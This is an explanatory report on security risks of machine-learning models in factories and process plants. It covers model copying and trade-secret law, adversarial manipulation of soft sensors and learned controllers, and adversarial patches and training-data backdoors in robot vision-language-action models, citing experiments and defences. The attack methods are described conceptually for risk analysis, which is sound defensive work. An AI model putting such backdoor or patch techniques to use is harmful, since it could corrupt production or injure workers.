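For an attacker inside the network, stealing files is almost always easier than extracting secrets by querying a model. The attacker can read a dimension directly from a drawing but would have to probe a model to infer it, and copying the model file gives them the exact model without any queries. In 2018, a US jury convicted Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, of stealing control software from its American supplier AMSC. Sinovel had recruited an AMSC employee in Austria, who downloaded the source code.

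Practitioners' experience supports this. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. When they described how someone had got around their systems, three described evasion, two poisoning and six data breaches, but none described a stolen model. However, copying a model by querying it looks like ordinary use, so victims might not notice it. Few respondents seem to have worked for manufacturers, as the largest groups were in healthcare and IT security.

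Extraction makes more sense for someone who can't access the files, such as a customer of a cloud inspection service. A partner in federated learning can also study the updates without breaking into anything. One respondent worried that clients could use membership inference to learn about their competitors, and five said that a stolen model would benefit a competitor.

### What trade-secret law protects

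The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, though these don't have to be perfect. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, from the same year, sets a similar test. If the integrator sold its inspection machine with an unencrypted model file and no confidentiality clause, it would have trouble arguing that the model was a secret.

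Both laws allow reverse engineering. The US act excludes it from its definition of "improper means". The EU directive lets people observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A rival may therefore buy a lighter and measure it.

It is unclear whether copying a model by querying it counts as reverse engineering. The rival can argue that it only tested a product offered to the public. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) notes that extraction can exploit information that the model reveals legally. The owner can reply that a cloud customer never possesses the model and that the terms of service forbid copying. The EU directive lets such terms restrict reverse engineering, within limits. In the US, breaking a duty of secrecy is improper, but a promise not to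 reverse-engineer may not count as such a duty.

The closest US precedents concern a database and a chemical plant rather than models. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could request a single quote. That ruling helps the owner of a copied model, but it concerned copying from a database, and a copied network contains no part of the original file. In 1970, another appeals court ruled that photographing an unfinished DuPont chemical plant from a hired aircraft was improper, because DuPont could not reasonably have been expected to put a roof over the site. A court might view hiding a phone beside a 3D printer the same way.

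A lawsuit also comes after the secret has left the building, so companies still need technical protection.

### What protection costs

*Query limits* slow copying. At 1,000 queries a day, Carlini and colleagues' 3 million queries would take eight years. But an honest customer who inspects one lighter a second needs 86,400 queries a day, and a limit that allows this would let an attacker make 3 million in about five weeks. The attacker can also open several accounts. No practical limit protects a linear soft sensor, which can be copied with four queries.

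*Coarser outputs* reveal less per query. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) explains that copying a model takes more queries when it returns only labels than when it returns confidence scores or numerical predictions. If the soft sensor rounded its output to whole percentages, queries 2 and 4 would return 71 and 70, which would suggest multipliers of 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and −0.2. The rival could still reduce the rounding error in each multiplier to at most 0.02 by changing each input by 50 units, if the service accepted such extreme values. Coarser outputs would also give operators less detail. An inspector who sees only "good" or "bad" can't pick out the borderline lighters for a second look.

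*Watermarking* teaches a model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, so that its owner can recognise a copy, but it doesn't prevent copying. Teaching these deliberate errors takes training effort. To check a suspected copy, the owner must be able to query it, which is impossible if a rival uses it only inside its own factory. A copy made by querying the original may also lack the watermark, because the attacker is unlikely to have sent the secret inputs.

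*Differential privacy* adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the result much. The parameter ε (unrelated to the attack strength of the same name) limits this effect. Including or leaving out one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is a change of about 10% when ε = 0.1.

Adding noise reduces accuracy more when there is less data. A standard method for publishing the average of *n* temperatures that lie within a 10 °C range adds noise with a typical size of 10 / (*n* × ε). With ε = 0.1, the noise is about 0.1 °C for 1,000 readings, which hardly matters, but 5 °C for 20 readings, which makes the average useless. A factory with few examples of a rare fault is closer to the second case. In Yang and colleagues' tests, defences based on noise often made the model much less accurate.

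If differential privacy hides only single readings, an attacker may still recognise a plant from thousands of them, as Johansson and colleagues' results suggest. Differential privacy also isn't designed to hide a scrap rate, which hardly changes when one record is removed. The lighter maker could instead train on equal numbers of good and bad lighters, so that the data no longer contained the true rate. Yang and colleagues tested a similar form of resampling, which also often reduced accuracy.

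## How does a wrong prediction become lost production or a dangerous process?

A wrong prediction has a physical effect only when a person or a controller acts on it. How soon that happens depends mostly on how much authority the plant has given the model.

### Advice, set points and direct control

An *advisory* model displays a forecast or recommendation, and a person decides what to do. A *supervisory* model changes the targets of the ordinary controllers, within limits engineers have chosen, and those controllers move the valves. A model with *direct control* moves the valves, heaters or pumps itself.

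The best-documented case of direct control is a purification tower at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from other hydrocarbons. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The automation company Yokogawa trained a controller to do this by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries actions and learns which score best.

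The model was trained on a simulator, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article. For the next six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators entered the ones they agreed with. In early 2022 it controlled the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it after a field test of almost a year, and by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS. The company kept its existing alarms and safety systems, added rule-based limits on the model, and let operators switch it off.

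Several controllers of the same type now run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reported that the use of steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, fell by 10% to 15%, but the two companies were still evaluating the system that October.

Some plants also use supervisory models. *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, by Buenemann of Imubit, describes a US refinery where the company's model sends new targets to the control system every minute. PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* names Big West Oil, a refiner in Utah, as an Imubit customer, and Imubit lists Oxbow, which runs petroleum coke kilns this way. Nearly all these accounts come from vendors or their customers, who have little reason to publicise failures. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in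 the loop.

### A soft sensor that reads 5 °C low

Suppose a reactor should run at 350 °C. A soft sensor estimates the temperature at its centre, where no thermometer lasts long, and a controller adjusts the heater by the rule

new heat = old heat + k × (350 − estimate)

where k is a fixed number. This is an *integrating* controller, which keeps adding heat for as long as the estimate is below the target. An attacker now alters the soft sensor's inputs so that every estimate is 5 °C too low. If each adjustment closes half of the remaining gap, the temperatures change like this:

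| Adjustments made | True temperature (°C) | Estimate on the screen (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350.0 | 345.0 |
| 1 | 352.5 | 347.5 |
| 2 | 353.8 | 348.8 |
| 3 | 354.4 | 349.4 |
| 10 | 355.0 | 350.0 |

The heat stops changing only when the estimate equals 350 °C, and by then the true temperature is 355 °C. The operator sees a brief dip that corrects itself, or hardly any dip if the attacker introduces the error slowly enough.

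A controller without integration would leave a visible error on the screen. Suppose it sets the heat in proportion to the gap, like the cooling valve on the resin vessel, and each degree of gap adds enough heat to warm the reactor by 4 °C. The true temperature then rises by x = 4 × (5 − x), which gives x = 4 °C. The reactor settles at 354 °C while the screen shows 349 °C, 1 °C below target. Engineers add integration to remove this remaining error, but in this case that also removes the visible sign of a problem.

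The higher temperature still shows in the heater's power consumption. If the reactor loses heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than a 20 °C room, holding it at 355 °C instead of 350 °C takes 335/330 of the power, or 1.5% more. An operator would probably miss that, but an anomaly detector that compares power consumption with the temperature reading might catch it.

A separate trip could cut off the heater at 370 °C, using its own thermometer in the outlet pipe, where we assume the temperature is the same as at the centre. At 355 °C the trip correctly does nothing, because the reactor is still within its safe range. If the attacker makes the soft sensor read 25 °C low, the controller heats the reactor towards 375 °C, but the trip cuts off the heater at 370 °C, so the plant loses production and the reactor survives. A trip that relied on the soft sensor would receive a reading of 350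 °C however hot the reactor became.

An attacker who wants to avoid the trip can therefore raise the temperature by almost 20 °C. Even a 5 °C rise can spoil the product. An unwanted side reaction with an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol (a measure of how sharply its rate depends on temperature) runs about 17% faster at 355 °C than at 350 °C. Seals and furnace tubes also age faster. Engineers can't prevent this by lowering the trip to 355 °C, because ordinary fluctuations would then repeatedly shut down the plant.

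Ordinary thermometers also drift and can cause the same control errors, but a technician can check a thermometer against a better one. That check is often impossible with a soft sensor.

### Experiments on soft sensors

In *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked a soft sensor used in growing silicon crystals for semiconductors. The sensor uses eight readings, such as heater power and crystal diameter, to estimate the ratio of the crystal's pulling speed to the temperature gradient at its growing surface. Crystal makers keep this ratio within a narrow range to limit defects.

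In the scenario, the attacker intercepts the data and uses a copy of the model to work out how to change it. The researchers' own method altered each reading by at most 5% of its range and raised the soft sensor's average error from 0.0012 to 0.0031. Three other methods raised it to between 0.0032 and 0.0114, but the researchers considered the one with the largest effect impractical because it shifted the estimates so much.

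Comparing the estimates with a model based on the physics of crystal growth would not have helped operators here, because the attack steered the estimates to within 0.0002 of the physical model's on average. The physical model was a poor check because it must itself have been wrong by almost 0.003, more than twice the soft sensor's error before the attack.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Soft Sensors*, report a more reassuring result for a soft sensor that estimates how far heat has distorted a rotor. Small alterations, which detectors mostly miss, raised the sensor's average error by only 8% to 36%. The study's detector recognised larger alterations with at least 98.42% accuracy, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden may be able to cause only a modest error.

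Both teams measured the error in the estimate but not how a controller would have responded to it, and an average error doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The direction matters because errors that alternate between high and low largely cancel out in a slow process, while a smaller error that always has the same sign shifts the process for as long as it lasts, as in the 350 °C reactor.

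### Experiments on learned controllers

A reinforcement-learning controller may be easier to mislead because each action it takes changes the situation it faces next. Pasikhani and colleagues describe two published attacks that exploit this. In one, the attacker falsifies readings only when the controller strongly prefers one action to the others, because a mistake then does the most harm. In the other, the attacker predicts how the controller will respond and steers it step by step into a chosen state. The inventors of these attacks tested both on video games.

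There is less evidence from industry. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists false readings that destabilise a power grid's frequency, corrupted reward signals in energy pricing and altered commands to actuators. Most of its examples come from energy networks, and researchers have usually run such experiments in simulation. Comparable figures for a learned controller in a chemical plant are hard to find, so nobody can say how far a false level reading would move the valves at Yokkaichi.

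*Attack Resilient Cloud Based Control Systems for Industry 4.0* did use a physical test rig, which a controller steered from the cloud. Its detection system caught the attacks in time and kept the rig stable. This is encouraging for plants that install such a system, but it is little evidence of how plants without one would fare.

### Experiments on remaining-life forecasts

Researchers have attacked predictive maintenance mainly on C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines. Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning*, fed false sensor data, either continuously or at intervals, to three neural networks that predict an engine's remaining life. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, then applied the fast gradient sign method and an iterative version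 of it to data from 14 sensors. Before the attack, the best network had a root mean square error of 7.62 operating cycles. All three networks were vulnerable, and data changes computed for one also worked on the others.

An attacker can try to make maintenance happen too early or too late. Early maintenance wastes parts and working hours, and it is the only risk that CISA and its partners mention in their hypothetical generator example. Late maintenance is usually worse. If a factory services a press when its predicted remaining life falls below 30 days, a prediction that is always 30 days too high won't reach that threshold until the day the press breaks.

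A planner may distrust the forecast, or a mechanic may hear the bearing failing. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that no earlier work had traced an attack on such a forecast through a software agent to the maintenance decision the agent sends out. The older experiments therefore show that attackers can falsify forecasts, but not how often a false forecast would lead to a breakdown.

### False alarms

An attacker can also disrupt a plant by making healthy equipment look faulty. This may be easier than hiding a particular fault, since any false alarm is enough.

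Even without an attacker, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. A model that checks a production line once a minute and wrongly reports a fault 0.5% of the time raises about 7 false alarms a day, or 216 in 30 days. If the line has one real fault in that time, more than 99% of the alarms are false. An attacker who doubled the false alarm rate would probably only make the model look badly tuned.

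If an alarm stops the line automatically, each false alarm halts production until the line is restarted. Even false alarms that only appear on a screen take up operators' attention. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors can cause safety incidents as well as downtime, because they distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

Staff may eventually switch the model off. Buenemann writes that operators turn a controller on or off depending on whether they trust its moves. Imubit's *AIO Insights & Resources* claims that plants disable roughly 65% of advanced process control projects within three years if nobody maintains them. Imubit hopes to replace this older kind of model-based control, so its figure deserves some scepticism, but it fits the general experience that operators don't put up with unreliable automation for long. An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms for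 a few weeks, then tampering with the process once the detector is off.

If the controller at Yokkaichi were switched off, operators would have to go back to adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, and after four years without doing so, some may be out of practice. CISA and its partners list this loss of manual skill among the risks of AI.

### How one wrong number spreads

The historian in the reactor example records 350 °C while the reactor runs at 355 °C. The maintenance model uses that record and underestimates how fast the furnace tubes are ageing. No maintenance is scheduled, so the scheduling system books another month of orders. When the laboratory finds too much by-product, the quality system shows a normal temperature, so engineers start looking for a fault in the raw material. The three systems appear to agree because they all use the same false temperature. If the company then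 retrains its models on that month's data, they learn to associate 350 °C with bad batches.

Errors can also spread through the process itself. At the refinery that Buenemann describes, changes at the crude tower altered the material reaching a reactor downstream. The reactor's learned controller became less beneficial, and the team had to retrain the model on the new feed, even though no attack had taken place.

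That controller also weighs its choices by each product's market value, using a price list that the refinery updates periodically. A wrong price could change the reactor's temperature, although only within the engineers' limits. An attacker without access to the plant network might still be able to get to the price list.

Chigullapally and colleagues warn that a local breach can spread through connected industrial systems and halt production, and CISA and its partners say that tighter coupling raises the risk of cascading failure. Speed makes this worse, and PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes software agents that turn business plans into new set points every few minutes. A planner who phoned the control room before changing a target would be slower, but might ask why the target had moved.

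### Do inertia and operators absorb most errors?

Heavy equipment changes slowly, which largely protects it from brief prediction errors but not from long ones. Plant engineers often cite this slowness, along with human supervision, as the reason most wrong predictions do no harm. Suppose the 350 °C reactor takes an hour to cover 63% of the way to a new temperature. A 5 °C error in the estimate that lasts one minute then moves the true temperature by 5 × (1 − e^(−1/60)) ≈ 0.08 °C. The same error lasting four hours moves it by 4.9 °C, so a competent attacker would choose the longer error.

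The record at Yokkaichi partly supports the engineers, though nobody is known to have attacked the model there. Operators could leave the valves alone for about 15 minutes at a time, so the tower tolerates short mistakes. The model has also run through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C.

Companies also install these models partly to reduce their margin for error. The refinery used to measure the flash point of its diesel, the temperature at which the vapour can ignite, three or four times a day in the laboratory. Because the results were imprecise, it kept the flash point several degrees above the legal or contractual minimum. With a live estimate from the model, it reduced that margin and made more diesel. If the margin shrank from, say, 5 °C to 2 °C, an estimate 3 °C too high would have been harmless before but would now put the diesel below the minimum.

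Operators are a weaker safeguard if their screen shows the same false estimate that misleads the controller. They also get used to a model's odd behaviour. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators in the 35-day trial phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They now feel comfortable with it, which is good for production but means that a strange valve movement no longer prompts a phone call.

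Fast machinery gets little help from either safeguard. A press can complete a stroke before an operator has looked up.

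## Can an attack on a robot's model injure someone?

An attack on a robot's model could injure someone, but the published experiments have measured failed tasks rather than injuries. A heated reactor responds slowly enough to protect it from brief errors, but a robot arm can cross its workspace in about a second, so even a brief error could injure a person standing beside it. The risk depends on whether people can get within the arm's reach and whether something other than the attacked model stops the arm in time.

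### Taught movements and chosen movements

A conventional factory robot repeats movements that a person has taught it. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) describes programming a Yaskawa arm to assemble a four-part model rocket. An operator used a handheld control to move the arm to each position, saved the position and chose how the arm should travel to the next one. Such robots usually work inside a fence, and a switch on the gate stops them when someone opens it. A picture left in the workspace has no effect, because the robot doesn't use images to choose its path. An attacker would have to change the program in the controller.

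A robot with a vision-language-action (VLA) model works out its movements from the latest camera images. It can pick up parts that arrive in any position, but anyone who can change the scene can also change the movement. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, set out the steps in OpenVLA, an openly published model that many attack experiments use:

1. A vision network turns each small region of the image into a list of numbers.
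2. A second network converts these lists into the form in which a language model handles words.
3. The language model processes them together with the words of the instruction, such as "put the bolt in the tray".
4. An output stage produces seven numbers. Three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it.

The arm makes the movement, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats.

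In step 3, the model uses *attention*, which gives each region of the image a score and turns the scores into shares of influence:

share of a region = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all regions

Suppose the bolt and the gripper each score 3 and the rest of the table scores 1. The bolt's share of the attention is 20.1 / (20.1 + 20.1 + 2.7) = 47%. A printed patch that scores 5 adds 148.4 to the sum and cuts the bolt's share to 11%, although the bolt looks the same. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in OpenVLA, where the attention collapsed onto the paper's test patch and stayed there throughout the task.

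An attacker can leave such a patch in the camera's view without access to the factory's network. Designing the patch takes more preparation, because the attacker computes gradients, as in the attacks on fault diagnosis models, on a copy of the robot's model or a similar one. Averaging over many random angles, positions and brightness levels helps the printed patch work under real conditions.

The first error also leads to others. In simulated tests in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the robot's first movement after the patch appeared was usually 30 to 60 degrees off course. The next image the model receives shows the gripper in an unfamiliar place, and the model may have learned little about recovering from there.

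### Attack or plain fragility?

A patch can disturb a robot simply because it is a strange object on the table. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) separated this effect from the attack by also testing a patch with a random pattern. The tests used five *policies*, the robotics term for models that choose actions. Two are VLA models, and the other three are "world action models", which also use predictions of how the scene will change.

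The tests ran on LIBERO, a simulator with four suites of mostly household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each policy attempted 100 episodes per suite under each condition. The researchers laid a 25 cm square patch under an object that the robot had to move. They optimised the patch's pattern on one policy, FastWAM, and used nothing from the other four. The table shows average success for the version of the patch that worked best on FastWAM.

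| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Share of the loss that a random patch also causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% | 53% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 11% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% | 21% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% | 19% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 26% | 25% |

FastWAM lost 63 percentage points, 33 of them from the random patch alone. A patterned delivery note could probably stop such a robot by accident, so the robot has much the same weakness as the noise-sensitive models in the chemical plant benchmark.

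LaWAM is the more worrying case for security. It coped well with random patches, so it would have seemed robust in a test with ordinary clutter. But it lost 62 points with the optimised patch, which the researchers had designed without using LaWAM.

The effect depended largely on where the patch lay. When the researchers moved it to fixed spots on the table, away from the object, FastWAM succeeded in 73% to 86% of episodes. When they put it under the second of two objects, the five policies completed only 7 of 300 episodes, but in 90% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly. An attacker could therefore choose which part the robot mishandles, although hiding a 25 cm sheet under that part would be harder in a factory than in a simulator.

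### Tests on real arms

Wang and colleagues printed an 18 cm patch and mounted it in the workspace of a ROKAE arm running OpenVLA. They ran 50 trials per task and condition. The patch cut success from 72% to 12% when the arm had to put a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% when it had to move a toy tiger between bowls. With so few trials, the true success rates for the bottle task could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83% without the patch and from 6% to 24% with it. The drop is far too large to be chance, but the physical trials did not test a random patch for comparison, so part of the drop may be what any patch would cause. The arm also failed more than a quarter of the time without the patch, so it is a long way from production work.

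Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition for each of three tasks on a PiPER tabletop arm. Average success fell from 72% to 23%.

Most patches look like coloured noise, which a worker might notice. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. A Franka arm putting a slice of bread into a basket froze when the printed patch came into view, resumed when someone removed it, and froze again when it returned. The researchers could also make the arm move forward when it shouldn't. They demonstrated the attack on only one task and gave no success rate. Their method can work without the model's parameters, but by default it sends about 205,000 queries to design one patch, so an attacker would want a private copy of the model to run them on.

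In this literature, results described as "physical" can come from a simulator. Lu and colleagues report "physical" results in which a patch cut one model's success rate from 98.25% to 40.25%, but the runs took place in the LIBERO simulator. They use "physical" to mean that they designed the patch on a model trained with recordings of real robots.

### Backdoors in robot models

Robots with VLA models learn from recorded demonstrations, so whoever supplies the demonstrations or trains the model may be able to plant a backdoor. *TMT* (2026) illustrates three published backdoors on a simulated task in which the robot should put two grocery items into a basket. When the trigger is present, the first backdoor makes the robot move away from the objects, and the second makes it pick up and carry a box marked as toxic instead. With the third, the robot approaches the right object but opens its gripper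 at the wrong moment. In a factory, this could make a robot drop a heavy part on someone's foot.

Making a robot complete a whole task of the attacker's choosing is harder than making it fail. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that did this with only 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. In one simulated suite, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials when the trigger object was present. Without the trigger, it completed its proper task in 95.2% of trials, compared with 97.6% for a clean model. A buyer could easily miss that difference in an acceptance test.

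An attacker must control the training as well as some of the data to get that result, because the method keeps the updates from clean and poisoned demonstrations apart until the end. Two earlier methods, which mix the poisoned demonstrations into ordinary training, reached at most 14.8% on the same tasks with the same 1%. A dishonest model supplier or integrator is therefore a bigger threat here than a firm that only contributes a few demonstrations.

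The trigger can be hard to spot. *FlowHijack* (2026) suggests ordinary details such as a potted plant in the background or a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt. A trigger tied to a person is especially dangerous because the robot would misbehave when somebody is nearby. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting position as the trigger, so nothing in the scene looks unusual, and reports over 90% success across five VLA models and five real-world tasks.

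### A defence and what it costs

Simple image filters barely help. Wang and colleagues tried compressing and blurring the pictures, and their patch still made about 80% of the simulated tasks fail, compared with 81% without the filters.

Zhang and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's vision network so that its features and attention with a patch in view stay close to those of the original model on clean images. In simulation, this cut the failure rate under their strongest patch from 100% to 28.6%, even when they redesigned the patch to attack the retrained model. The failure rate without a patch rose only from 23.2% to 23.5%. On the real arm, the success rate under attack rose from 23% to 65%, not far below the original model's 72% without a patch.

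The defence needs no extra computing time once the robot is running. The main burden is the retraining, which requires access to the model's internals, so a factory that rents a closed model would depend on its vendor. The defence also helped much less on long tasks, 57% of which still failed. The retrained model resisted patches made with three methods from other teams about equally well. But the researchers tested the defence only on OpenVLA, and they left tests against patches designed specifically to defeat it for later work.

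### From a failed task to an injury

The success rates above measure finished tasks, so a robot that freezes and one that swings into a bystander count equally as failures. Freezing is usually safer, but it can still bring a worker into the cell to find out what is wrong. If the arm behaves like the one in Han and colleagues' demonstration, it will start again when the worker clears away the patch. Plants normally require people to lock out a robot's power before they approach it, partly to guard against unexpected restarts.

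Other safeguards work automatically. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has had a new edition since 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as an "incomplete machine", and Part 2 covers the finished installation. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain that the new edition also absorbs a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, lists three forms of sharing:

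- In *hand-guided control*, a person moves the arm directly.
- In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track how far away people are. The robot slows down as someone approaches and stops if they come too close.
- *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below limits that depend on the part of the body.

The halt in the second case is a *protective stop*, which the safety system triggers automatically. The robot may resume once the cause is gone. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button.

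If these functions run separately from the VLA model, they keep the arm within its limits whatever movement the model outputs. Force limits give less protection from an object in the gripper. A push that would only bruise someone with a rounded gripper could cut them if the gripper held a blade. Engineers assess the risks for the tools and parts they expect the robot to handle, so a backdoor that makes the robot pick up something else could invalidate the assessment.

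### Half a second too late

Suppose the separation monitoring relies on a camera model, and a patch makes the model recognise an approaching person half a second late. The person walks at 1.6 m/s, a common assumption in such calculations, and the arm moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. During the delay, the gap shrinks by

(1.6 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.3 m.

To see what that does to the protection, compare it with the distance at which the robot must start to react. Leaving out the allowances for measurement errors and outstretched arms, the distance is

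(person's speed + robot's speed) × reaction time + person's speed × stopping time + braking distance.

If the system normally reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop, the safe distance is 2.6 × 0.1 + 1.6 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.89 m. At 2.6 m/s, that gap closes in 0.34 seconds, so with the extra half second, the arm would hit the person at full speed before it began to brake. The safe distance would then be 2.19 m, which is longer than the reach of many arms.

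Manufacturers have a reason to want shorter distances between people and robots, because robots then stop less often. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) point out that standard monitoring causes needless stops because it assumes a person moves at constant speed. They tested a method on a UR10e arm, using the person's acceleration as well to predict the smallest gap between person and robot. Such methods keep the robot working, but they need more detailed information about how people move. A plant that got this information from a machine learning model analyzing camera images would be relying on that model for safety.

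### Scanner or neural network?

Many safety functions work without recognising anything. A safety laser scanner measures how long its light takes to return and stops the robot if any object is in the protected zone, whether it is a person or a pallet. The table gives the usual basis for each function.

| Safety function | What it usually relies on | Could a printed patch affect it? |
|---|---|---|
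| Emergency stop, gate switch | Electrical contacts | No |
| Speed limit, monitored standstill | Joint position sensors | No |
| Force limit | Motor current or force sensors | No |
| Stop when anything enters a zone | Certified laser scanner or light curtain | No |
| Stop when a camera recognises a person | Neural network | Yes |
| The VLA model's own avoidance of people | Neural network | Yes |

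Researchers showed in 2019 that a person holding a printed board could go undetected by a widely used person detector. If a model only adds warnings to those of a scanner, the scanner still provides basic protection when the model fails in this way. The risk is greater if the model decides when the scanner may ignore something, for example by telling pallets from people, because the scanner's protection then depends on the model being right.

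There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many robots on sale in 2026 use each type. Certified scanners and switches remain the conventional choice, but the OECD's list of factory uses of AI already includes systems that switch off heavy machinery when they detect a person nearby. Buyers can ask for the *performance level* of each safety function, which grades how rarely it fails dangerously on a scale from a to e. Level d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. IBF Solutions reports that weak robots in the standard's new Class 1 usually need only level b, while other robots face higher requirements. If a supplier can't give a level for its person detection, the plant shouldn't rely on it to protect anyone. Even a good grade covers only accidental failures, not those an attacker causes deliberately.

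The standard also doesn't cover some areas where VLA models may be most useful. Hartmann and colleagues list applications on mobile platforms among the exclusions from Part 1.

### Faults that leave the factory

A robot can also injure someone who has never been near it. If it seats a fuel valve in a lighter half a millimetre too high, the lighter may leak months later in a customer's hand. A scanner would not react, because nobody entered its zone. The standard's new cybersecurity requirements probably wouldn't cover this either, because ANSI, the US standards body, says they apply only as far as they concern the robot's safety.

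Aftabi and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers hacked an industrial robot's controller. An attacker could change the robot's path or control settings and cause defects in the products while the operator's screen showed normal work. That attack did not involve a learned model. The patch experiments don't show the same danger, because they mostly made robots fail in ways that a worker or the next machine on the line would notice. A backdoor seems better suited to causing small, repeated errors, but the published ones are designed to make robots drop objects, handle the wrong ones or abandon tasks, so a hidden assembly fault from a corrupted robot model is still a conjecture.

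### Comparing the robot with a camera

Aftabi and colleagues put a camera above a robot arm to catch an intruder who falsifies the robot's reports. The robot's controller cannot access the camera. Software outlines the arm in every frame, and a small model estimates the six joint angles from the outline. The detector compares these with the angles that the robot reports and raises an alarm if they differ more than usual for that moment in the cycle.

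The researchers trained the detector on ten normal cycles of the rocket assembly, then lowered the gripper's final position by 2 mm to 5 cm while replaying normal joint angles to the detector. The detector raised alarms even at 2 mm, which is hard to see and no more than the tolerance of the rocket's parts. Each test had only three repetitions. A replay with no change in position would have been a useful comparison, because a slight timing difference between the video and the replayed angles might also set off alarms.

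The threshold allows false alarms in 0.5% of frames, or roughly three in every 21-second cycle of about 634 frames. An operator would have to wait for several alarms close together before stopping the line.

The camera's estimate of the angles is off by about 2 degrees on average, or around 2.5 cm at the end of a 70 cm arm. The detector can still find much smaller changes because these errors are nearly the same in every cycle, so it can subtract them. This works for a robot that repeats a taught path but would work much less well for one that moves differently each time. Aftabi and colleagues expect such robots to need more cameras or richer image data.

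The comparison also wouldn't detect an attack that uses a printed patch, because the robot would still report its joint angles correctly. The camera and the report would match even though the arm went to the wrong place.

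## What do language-model assistants and agents add to the risk?

Language-model assistants give an attacker a way into a plant through ordinary text, such as a maintenance note or a supplier's offer. If the assistant is an agent, the attacker may also be able to use that text to change a program or move a machine. Even without an attacker, these models make mistakes in control code that ordinary checks can miss.

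### What the tools do in 2026

The products differ mostly in how much they can do without a person. Honeywell (2026) launched Experion Operations Assistant in March. It only advises, using language models to analyse plant data and warn control-room operators of trouble. In pilots with companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies, its warnings came 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm on average. Beckhoff, a German automation company, sells TwinCAT CoAgent for Engineering, which searches manuals and suggests PLC code and settings.

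Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent writes PLC code and configures devices inside TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers. It checks its own output, then hands it to an engineer for review. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, it also reads electrical design files and spreadsheets and sets up the equipment listed there. More than 100 companies in 19 countries have used it.

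Some assistants can act on a running machine. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations* describes one that monitors process values, ranks alarms and helps technicians find faults. Beckhoff's *Physical AI with TwinCAT CoAgent for Operations* (2025) demonstrates it turning spoken commands into robot movements. The trade publication IndustryEMEA explains that the language model supplies the path parameters and an ordinary controller calculates the motion. The controller makes the motion predictable, but wrong parameters can still send the robot to the wrong place.

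Experion Cognition, which Honeywell (2026) announced in June, has the most authority. It makes some decisions automatically and acts "on behalf of the operator" to resolve abnormal situations. Honeywell demonstrated it at a Borouge petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi and planned to start selling it in the third quarter. The announcement mentions "AI models" but not language models, so it is unclear how far the risks below apply to it.

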